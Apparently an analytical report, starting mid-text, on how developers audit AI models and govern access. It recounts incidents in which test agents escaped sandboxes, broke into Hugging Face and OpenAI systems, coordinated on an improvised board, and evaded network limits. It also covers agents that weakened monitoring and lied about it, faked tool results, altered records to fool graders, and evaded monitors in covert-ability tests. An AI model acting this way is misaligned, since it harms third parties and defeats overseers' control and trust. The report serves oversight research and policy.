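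| Same attacks, with the safeguards then in use | 2.0% | 6.5% |

The first two rows look like a trade-off, since the model refused fewer bad requests but helped with more good ones. The web results show no gain to offset the decline. The card nevertheless describes the Mythos models as Anthropic's most resilient yet against prompt injection. That is true of Mythos 5 on an outside benchmark, where an attacker with 100 tries succeeded 4.8% of the time, compared with 6.1% for Mythos Preview. An agent's result on one prompt injection test evidently doesn't reliably predict how safe it will be in a browser.

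Anthropic responded to the browser result by building new safeguards, which stopped every attack in the 129 test scenarios. This is a good example of an audit leading to a repair, but the safeguards were tested on the same scenarios that exposed the problem. A new set of attacks would be a better test.

Mythos 5 also mentioned tests more often than most recent Claude models. Anthropic's measures of evaluation awareness disagreed with one another, which Anthropic attributes partly to noise and partly to the concept covering several things. Anthropic put more weight on audits that used real company code and real sandboxes, which the model seemed to find hard to distinguish from ordinary work. Once again, suppressing the model's awareness made no dramatic difference. When testers at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, prompted the model to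 identify evaluations, it could do so in many cases.

A model may consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is. If it raised the possibility just as often in real work, it could not save its good behaviour for tests. A high rate of suspicion in tests is therefore hard to interpret without the rate in real use, which Anthropic measured for Mythos Preview. Comparing violations in runs with and without signs of suspicion would also help, but a more suspicious model requires a larger test. If 95% of scenarios aroused suspicion, a test of 1,000 would leave only about 50 without it.

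The risk rating changed little at first. The June card rated the risk of serious harm from misaligned models as very low, though higher than before Mythos Preview. Its summary originally said "low", but Anthropic corrected this two weeks later to match the detailed section. In July, the card for Claude Opus 5 repeated that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, and Anthropic reported no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5.

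In August, Anthropic raised its risk estimate from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. Anthropic later explained that it still thought its arguments probably supported the lower rating, but that disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. It raised the rating because of this uncertainty, not because an audit had found a worse model. The incidents also showed that an evaluation can itself be a risky form of access. Anthropic has since hardened its test environments and set requirements for partners who run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

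The rating stayed at "low" for Mythos 5.1 in September. On the automated audit, the model behaved slightly worse than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. It was also better at avoiding detection. In LinuxArena, a test of covert abilities, it succeeded without being caught 22% of the time without extended reasoning and 13.9% of the time with it. Mythos Preview had reached 15% in both settings, but against an older monitor.

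Anthropic argues that each model should be judged against the monitor in use at the time. It had replaced the older monitor with a stronger one, so it concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly better placed to undermine oversight than Mythos Preview had been. The reasoning is sound, although 22% is still higher than 15%. Judging models this way also means that the safety of a new model depends on somebody upgrading the monitor. Anthropic also acknowledged that its evidence about alignment was somewhat weaker for Mythos 5.1, because it had less experience of using the model internally than it had with Mythos 5 when it wrote the August report.

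### Checks by outsiders

A developer that audits its own model chooses the tests, interprets the results and decides what to publish. thezvi was at first sceptical of Anthropic's periodic risk reports but came to value them because they disclose mistakes that the company could have kept to itself. thezvi says this view assumes that Anthropic isn't leaving out the worst.

To check its reporting, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a draft of the alignment section of the Mythos 5 card, along with access to many internal discussions, and asked whether the draft was fair. The model judged the draft fair and listed some limits, such as details that Anthropic had withheld for competitive reasons. It also wrote as though it were the model under review, and Anthropic thought the tone was slightly warmer than the model's list of concerns merited. Such a reviewer can read far more than a person could, but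 it comes from the company whose work it is reviewing.

Outside testers are more independent, though they often depend on the developer for information. Before the release of Mythos 5.1, METR had access to the model and its visible reasoning for ten business days. It relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own. The model did much better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 in a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, but it remained below expert level at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments.

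In findings that Anthropic printed in the system card, METR concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR tested only the model's capabilities, and said it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

The UK AI Security Institute placed Mythos 5 in sessions whose earlier steps already showed it compromising research, and found that it continued more often than earlier models had. Anthropic does not consider this actively dangerous, because the model had not chosen those first steps itself. For the same reason, the result does not measure how often the model would sabotage research on its own. It still matters how the model responds to such steps, because an agent in a long session reads its own earlier actions.

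Some outside tests don't produce a usable answer. METR could not obtain a meaningful estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR gives the model tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If the model fails too few of the long tasks, the curve has no clear halfway point. The method also needs a firm rule about which successes count, because counting runs where the model reached the right result by cheating as successes can give a much longer horizon than counting them as failures. An inconclusive result doesn't show that a model's capability is low, and a reviewer who needs a capability estimate before granting access still doesn't have one.

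In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own alignment and safety tests on the other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well overall as its own Claude models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with harmful requests. Models from both companies sometimes attempted blackmail in contrived scenarios. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more but made more mistakes.

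A rival has less reason to be lenient and brings tests that the developer may not have thought of. But it knows the models less well, so it may set them up badly or misread what they do. The models in the exchange had already been released, so the results came too late to affect that decision.

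## Records of misbehaviour in training, testing and use

Audits mostly find problems that somebody thought to test for, while incident records cover what models did during other activities, such as training runs or ordinary work. In the most serious published case, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

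### The Hugging Face incident

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. In each of its 898 tasks, the agent is given a weakness in a program and has to use it to obtain a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it ran them without some of the safeguards in its customers' versions. The agents had no direct internet access, and OpenAI intended each to work alone.

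From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used a message board that one of them had improvised, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

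Many of these agents had tasks they couldn't complete. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from this group. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flags without attacking the programs. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have submitted the flags and passed. Instead they spent days trying to pass the nonexistent check by deception, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how it worked.

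Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and no sign of tampering with public models. Accounts differ on how far the agents got. OpenAI (2026) first said that its models had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. According to SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach*, Hugging Face later reconstructed the incident and found that the agents never reached its main production database. They got into other internal systems, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents shared private database records and code repositories on the message board. Some agents also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset, and others used other people's accounts on four more services.

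A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. By then, agents had also begun attacking OpenAI's own network, where they eventually gained full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and staff connected the activity to Hugging Face a day later.

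Earlier, in late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent using a similar message board during training, along with cases of forbidden internet access. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage. The security team closed the holes it knew about and allowed the tests to resume. OpenAI had not passed on the warning from training to the leaders handling the outage, who didn't know how much the agents had been communicating.

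### What it shows about testing models without safeguards

Wijk and colleagues found that neither of the OpenAI models used in the attack was helpful-only, though Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* made them sound that way by describing them as guardrail-free. About 95% of the agents ran an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public was already using, but with its cyber classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous requests) turned off. OpenAI removed some details of the research model's training from the investigators' report, so outsiders can't tell how much safety training it had received.

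The incident is therefore weak evidence about raw or helpful-only models, and better evidence about what happens when a developer removes the protections around a model that has already had a good deal of post-training. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt. Cartagena and Teixeira found a much smaller effect when they varied system prompts, though "could" suggests that OpenAI was quoting one of its better results. Even a hundredfold drop may leave many failures. If 3% of agents misbehaved without the protections, 0.03% would still do so with them, or 300 in a million tasks.

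Some safeguards have to be turned off in a capability test, but monitoring can stay on. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a person doesn't lower the agent's score, at least until someone intervenes. OpenAI was already monitoring many of its training runs and most internal coding work in this way, but not these tests. It later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay probably overstates how well the system works, since OpenAI had used the incident to improve its monitors, but it is still a strong argument for leaving monitors on when refusals are turned off.

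None of this establishes that GPT-5.6 Sol would attack a company while working for a customer. Few customers give thousands of copies of a model impossible hacking tasks, and customers' copies run with protections that the test lacked. But the incident doesn't rule it out either, because some of the attacking agents ran on Sol, the released model. Their 5% share depends partly on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched, so it doesn't show that Sol was less willing to join in. OpenAI has also published findings from the UK AI Security Institute, which caught Sol taking two unsanctioned actions on outside services during the institute's own tests. Those were also hacking tests, so they add little evidence about how Sol behaves in ordinary work.

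### OpenAI's other published cases

In the other cases, OpenAI had mostly given the agents tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. In one, the long-running model that OpenAI paused in 2026 was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on the public site GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions, got round the restrictions meant to keep it off the site, and published the results. Nobody was hurt, but OpenAI couldn't take the results back. Although it quickly closed the submission, competitors had already seen the new method, and several record-setting entries then built on it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

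OpenAI later found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long sessions. Training a model to remember them improved its behaviour. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier sessions with new safeguards, the safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

On 18 June 2026, an internal OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines got past repeated blocks on a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. It reached non-public files, including aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the portal doesn't hold individual data. In September, investigators were still checking a claim that the model had also written files to an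 internal server.

OpenAI noticed the breach only in August, while reviewing past activity for misalignment. The government's own systems had missed it, a failure that Australia is also investigating, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI emailed a public mailbox on 10 September, 84 days after the first access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Catching the breach in June could have helped the Australian government, and it would also have given OpenAI another warning about agents getting past restrictions before it launched the July tests.

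By September, detection was much faster. An OpenAI model in training had to identify the author of a blog post using an offline copy of the web. When its searches failed, it guessed which benchmark the question came from and searched that benchmark's data for the answer. Then it reached the live internet and sent 18 questions to another company's chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

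The practical harm was slight, but OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that the model couldn't reach the live internet, so it paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without internet access. The caution seems justified, because OpenAI had kept connections to a few outside services after the Hugging Face incident, for purposes such as logging, and Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI's own test agents found weaknesses in almost all of them.

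In October, ABC News reported two more cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. These cases may matter more than a break-in for the argument that monitoring can make up for uncertain alignment, because the agents weakened the protection OpenAI was relying on.

### Mythos Preview's monitored record

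Anthropic's reports on Claude Mythos Preview give rates as well as accounts of incidents, which makes them more useful in that respect. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. Its monitoring found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's completions (single responses). In training, the model tried to get round limits on network access in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%.

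These rates are low, but Anthropic trains models on a very large number of episodes. A million episodes would include 500 attempts at a rate of 0.05%, and 100 successes at a rate of 0.01%. The network limits stopped most attempts, but about one in five succeeded.

The rate per session would be higher than the rate per completion, because a long coding session can contain hundreds of completions. If each of 500 completions had an independent 0.01% chance of including an attempt, about 5% of such sessions would contain at least one (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰). The true share is probably lower, because 0.01% is an upper limit and attempts probably cluster within sessions.

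Nearly all of the significant incidents involved earlier versions, which is encouraging. Later training may well have helped, but the count doesn't measure how much, because it also depends on how much work each version did and with what tools. A fair comparison would need incidents per session for each version on similar jobs.

### The cases compared

The table puts the cases side by side.

| Case | Stage | Safety-tuned? | Access held | Harm | Earlier warning? |
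|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Capability test | GPT-5.6 Sol yes, research model unclear | Sandbox meant to have no internet access | Intrusion into Hugging Face and OpenAI's own network | Yes, in training from May |
| Results posted on GitHub | Internal evaluation | Unclear, more alignment training followed | Sandbox and company chat | Unreleased research made public | No, tests missed it |
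| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Internal evaluation | Unclear | Public websites | Non-public statistics and file names viewed | None known |
| Network access, September 2026 | Training | Still in training | Offline copy of the web | 18 questions sent to an outside chatbot | Yes, the July incident |
| Weakened monitoring, October 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Enough to change some monitoring | Weaker oversight | Unclear |
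| Mythos Preview | Training and internal use | Mostly earlier versions | Agent tools, with network limits in training | A few dozen significant incidents | Partly, from similar cheating in training |

The safety-tuning column is the least informative, because incident reports describe what a model did in far more detail than how its developer had trained it. They don't show whether more safety training would have prevented the failures. The access column shows that in several cases, agents ended up with more access than their developers intended. A rule that keeps a model away from real systems until it has passed its tests works only if the test environment can contain the model, and OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone.

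### Missing denominators and selective disclosure

Most published cases don't report the number of runs in which something similar could have happened. One breach in a thousand searches would be alarming, while one in a billion would mostly reflect the scale of testing. The information published on the Medicare case isn't enough to tell which rate is closer to the truth.

In the Hugging Face case, "tens of thousands" of agents means at least 20,000, so at most about 6% used the message board and at most about 3.5% joined the attack. But exposure to the board made a large difference. Of the 533 agents active on it during the height of the attack, more than 90% quickly took part. The roughly 700 attackers were not independent failures, because one agent's discovery could draw in hundreds of others. A tester running agents one at a time would have missed this, however many clean runs the test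 included, and the 3/n rule would have given a misleadingly low bound on the failure rate.

Counts also depend on how hard a developer looks for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it was searching old activity for misalignment, so a company that never searched could publish a shorter list without having safer models. Incidents that monitors miss don't appear in either the count or the rate.

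Developers also choose what to publish, and when. Transformer calculates that OpenAI disclosed the GitHub case at least ten weeks after it happened, and two months after celebrating the same model's success in mathematics. In September, outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day and admitted that it had not disclosed it. Later that month, OpenAI published its first six reports under a new disclosure policy. They did not include the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had known about since August. The policy has a slower track for cases that affect other organisations. This can give those organisations time to fix weaknesses, but it also delays news of some of the most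 serious incidents.

An outside investigation helps, but the developer can limit what it covers and reports. OpenAI did not pay Wijk and colleagues, and it shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts with them. But it also set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they noted. They agreed to leave out some questions, including how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

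About 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had faked, apparently as small experiments. There was far too much text for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigators didn't catch Sol lying, but they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The timeline and the approximate number of attackers are probably more reliable than any account of why the agents acted as they did.

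### Persistence, unclear instructions or misaligned aims

OpenAI's first explanation was that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Much of the evidence fits this explanation. The agents on the message board mostly had tasks that no model had ever solved, the agents driving the incident had used unusually large amounts of reasoning, and the September agent reached the internet only after its permitted searches had failed. If the explanation is right, the models mainly need to learn when to give up. OpenAI has since begun rewarding them for recognising a broken task and stopping safely.

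Over-persistence doesn't explain everything that happened in July. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments that could help other agents cheat, which a model fixated on its own score would be unlikely to do. Wijk and colleagues attribute this partly to a general inclination to help other agents. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication arose from training in which agents were supposed to work together. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised this was unauthorised, but went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to go. Other agents recognised the attack as unethical and left.

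Unclear instructions probably contributed to the GitHub case, since staff and the contest had told the model to do different things. But confusion about where to post doesn't explain why the model spent an hour getting round a restriction. In ExploitGym, agents were clearly told which weakness they could use, and they discussed that limit at length before trying to evade it. Several also noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. Better instructions would help a little, but the agents had understood many of the limits they broke.

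The hardest possibility to assess is that the agents had misaligned aims. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer, although altering records can look like an attempt to hide from people. This fits experiments by Højmark and colleagues, in which an OpenAI model became more sensitive to its grader as training went on. Habitually pursuing a grader's approval is a kind of misalignment, but it is very different from a hidden plan to take over a company's systems. It can still do much of the same damage, because a false record misleads a human reviewer whatever the agent's reason for creating it.

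OpenAI's analysis supports this middle explanation. During a training run that contributed to the research model, attempts to find hidden files and evaluation code became more common, and training reinforced them. The September case complicates this explanation, because the reward signal correctly penalised what the agent did. But a penalty comes only after an attempt, and habits from earlier training can survive for some time. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model.

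These explanations lead to different predictions, so developers could test them. An over-persistent model should behave much better when its tasks are solvable or when it has an easy way to stop. If unclear instructions are the problem, explicit limits should remove most of the misbehaviour. A model with lasting misaligned aims might misbehave even when its task is easy and its instructions are clear. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction doesn't show which explanation is right, because it came from changing the harness and the system prompt together. OpenAI said the October cases might be benign over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation for them, and persistence alone doesn't explain why an agent would deny what it had done.

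## What companies and governments require before access is widened

OpenAI wrote new rules for training and access after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had replaced most of its own policy earlier in 2026. Policies and laws show what a developer has promised or must do, which isn't always what it does. The value of an access requirement also depends on what evidence the developer has to produce, who can refuse permission, and whether the requirement applies before the developer's own staff start using the model.

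### OpenAI's reviews between stages

OpenAI's older rules, set out in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), are based on capability. A model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical level if it could open new ones. Staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. A group of internal safety leaders makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. A model at the High level must have adequate safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level must also have them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it.

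These rules left a gap for agents. OpenAI listed long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance and the undermining of safeguards only as research topics, with no thresholds, so no rule restricted access based specifically on a model's tendency to misbehave.

The scheme OpenAI published in November 2026 comes closer to filling the gap. Under it, OpenAI reviews a model's safety before moving it from sandboxed research to internal deployment, and again before release. Once staff start using a model, they can give it access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Containment is much less effective at that point, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system.

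Reviewers must judge whether all the protections together are enough for the model's abilities and access. OpenAI also tests how reliably a monitor can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, since monitoring is of little use if the model leaves its intentions out of its reasoning. The scheme clearly covers internal use but is vaguer about who decides, providing only that the company's determinations "may be" reviewed with the safety group and overseen by a board committee. The reviews seem to have consequences, since OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its standards.

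Since August 2026, OpenAI has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that check a model's activations at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after the first sign of trouble. OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, so most of the delay comes from deciding whether to give the order. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing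 cost of running the models it covers.

### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from safety-critical industries. Test scores become a safety case only when somebody explains why those scores, together with the other protections, make a stated use safe enough.

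OpenAI set out guidelines for safety cases in September 2026, eight days after a model in training reached the live internet. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before they start or continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities emerge in ways that make AI harder to analyse than aviation or nuclear power.

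The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express reports several specific proposals:

- Developers should track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block further progress.
- Automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide it.
- Records of what agents did should be tamper-proof.

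The review procedure is stricter than the one in OpenAI's older framework. Under the procedure 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone outside the group that wrote the safety case writes a dissent report looking for flaws in it, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case. Any one of them can veto the run, although they all work for the company that wants the model. Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

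OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them. They cover only reinforcement learning, so deployment depends on the separate reviews. In the September incident, OpenAI's safety case for the run rested on a false assumption about internet access, but because OpenAI had written the assumption down, staff could tell that the safety case had failed.

### Anthropic's change of approach

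In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other companies do not. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, though it acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

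thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that people had relied on the old promises and that breaking them makes future coordination harder. In a second post on the policy, thezvi calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". OpenAI has a narrower escape clause. It may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it has to confirm that this has happened, announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

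Anthropic still commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. For each model covered, the report must give the results of capability and alignment tests, describe the safeguards, estimate the remaining risk and explain why the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it only if the argument depends heavily on what competitors are doing.

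The reports cover internal models that could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier models. That always includes any model Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Between reports, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that it has such a model in internal use, so the analysis can come out weeks after staff start using the model. Any check beforehand is internal, like the 24-hour gate for Mythos Preview.

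Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is organised much like a safety case. It argues that hidden, severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, but that safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. The argument therefore depends mostly on the first claim. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such misalignment is 2% and the safeguards would fail 40% of the time. The combined risk is then 0.8%. If models recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, and the chance of misalignment should have been put at 10%, the combined risk rises to 4% with the same safeguards. Anthropic lists underestimating this evaluation awareness among the limitations of its argument.

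The same report shows how far practice can depart from policy. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap in one of the company's main safeguards. thezvi lists other failures that Anthropic disclosed, including unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Someone who had read only the policy would have assumed that these protections were working. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the failures, which are a good reason for somebody to check whether any company's written safeguards are working in practice.

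Google DeepMind also uses safety cases. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. A model that reaches one needs a safety case review before external release. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the company extended this requirement to large-scale internal deployments. Internal governance bodies decide whether the safety case is good enough. This approach gives less attention to smaller internal uses and to models below the critical levels, even though a model can misbehave well before it can automate research.

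### What the law adds

The European Union, California and New York mostly require developers of frontier models to have a safety procedure, describe it and report certain problems. None of them requires a developer to get a licence before using or releasing such a model.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with the binding AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to write a safety framework, test for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model when they put it on the European market. The company first judges whether the risk is acceptable, and the AI Office can demand information and impose fines. Companies also agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, but the main report is due when the model goes on the market, so a model used only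 inside a company may never need one.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they review risks before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. They must also address the risk that a model circumvents oversight during internal use, and send the state regular summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report on it. They must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

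SB 53 doesn't set a level of risk that a model must stay below, so a company can comply by writing a weak framework and following it. The original version of New York's RAISE Act would have banned deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legislature replaced that ban with rules modelled on California's, but gave developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

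Companies have some freedom in interpreting these duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with SB 53 and the EU code, covers models released to the public and "in some cases" internal ones, for risks from circumventing oversight. Its three tiers for loss of control range from a model that deceives only when heavily prompted to one whose evasion can't be reliably detected by monitors, but OpenAI calls most of this scale exploratory. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

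| Rules | Main evidence | Who decides | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's stage reviews | Tests of the model and its safeguards at each stage | The company, with oversight by a board committee | Covered |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Risk Report every three to six months | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Covered for the riskiest models |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Safety case at critical capability levels | Internal governance bodies | Covered for large-scale use of models that could speed up AI research |
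| EU code of practice | Safety framework and a report on each model | The company first, then the AI Office can intervene | Partly covered |
| California's SB 53 | Published framework and a report at release | The company | Framework must address it, and summaries go to the state |
| New York's RAISE Act | Largely as in California | The company | Largely as in California |

In September 2026, the US government chose a voluntary pledge over new regulation. NPR reports that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it at the White House, promising to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. According to NPR, no law requires outside evaluation, though the EU recommends it.

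### Whether companies can judge their own models

The case for letting developers judge their own models is that they know them best, since they have the training records, the unreleased versions and staff who use the models every day. But their judgements can rest on little evidence. By February 2026, Claude models were passing most of the tests that Anthropic used to measure autonomy, so the tests could no longer show how close a model was to automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's conclusion relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all agree, as many as one in six of their colleagues could plausibly disagree. The employees surveyed also worked for a company with an interest in the answer. Anthropic itself said in February that ruling out the threshold for automating AI research required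 more subjective assessments than it would like.

Outside testers have less of a stake in the result but often can't test models properly. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to five business days of testing OpenAI's Astra before the model's release but got four. A voluntary standard for such evaluations says at least 20 are often necessary. Testers told NPR there are no common rules about what they may see or what their reports must include. Some testers also have ties to the companies. METR uses AI companies' products without paying for all the computing power, and Accenture, which evaluates Anthropic's models, also has a business promoting Anthropic's tools.

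Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to improve outside evaluators' access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made a similar promise in September. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developer, whether models have tried to do so during internal use, and whether monitoring would detect such attempts.

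thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. The assessors can't read the company's Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. METR's first assessment covers a single training run. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI refused. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired in October argue that this structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, whereas Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review of its compliance about once a year.

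An assessor with an employee's access can find out that a safety case is weak, but the company still decides whether to go ahead. Shared standards would make such a finding harder to ignore. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI has called for international standards that define high-quality evidence. Without them, an evaluator and a developer can disagree about whether the same test results are good enough and have no agreed way to settle the question.

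### What developers disclose

Most developers of agents publish far less than these companies do. The *2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents, using public information and correspondence with their developers. It found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Of the 13 agents that worked with a high degree of autonomy, only four came with any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

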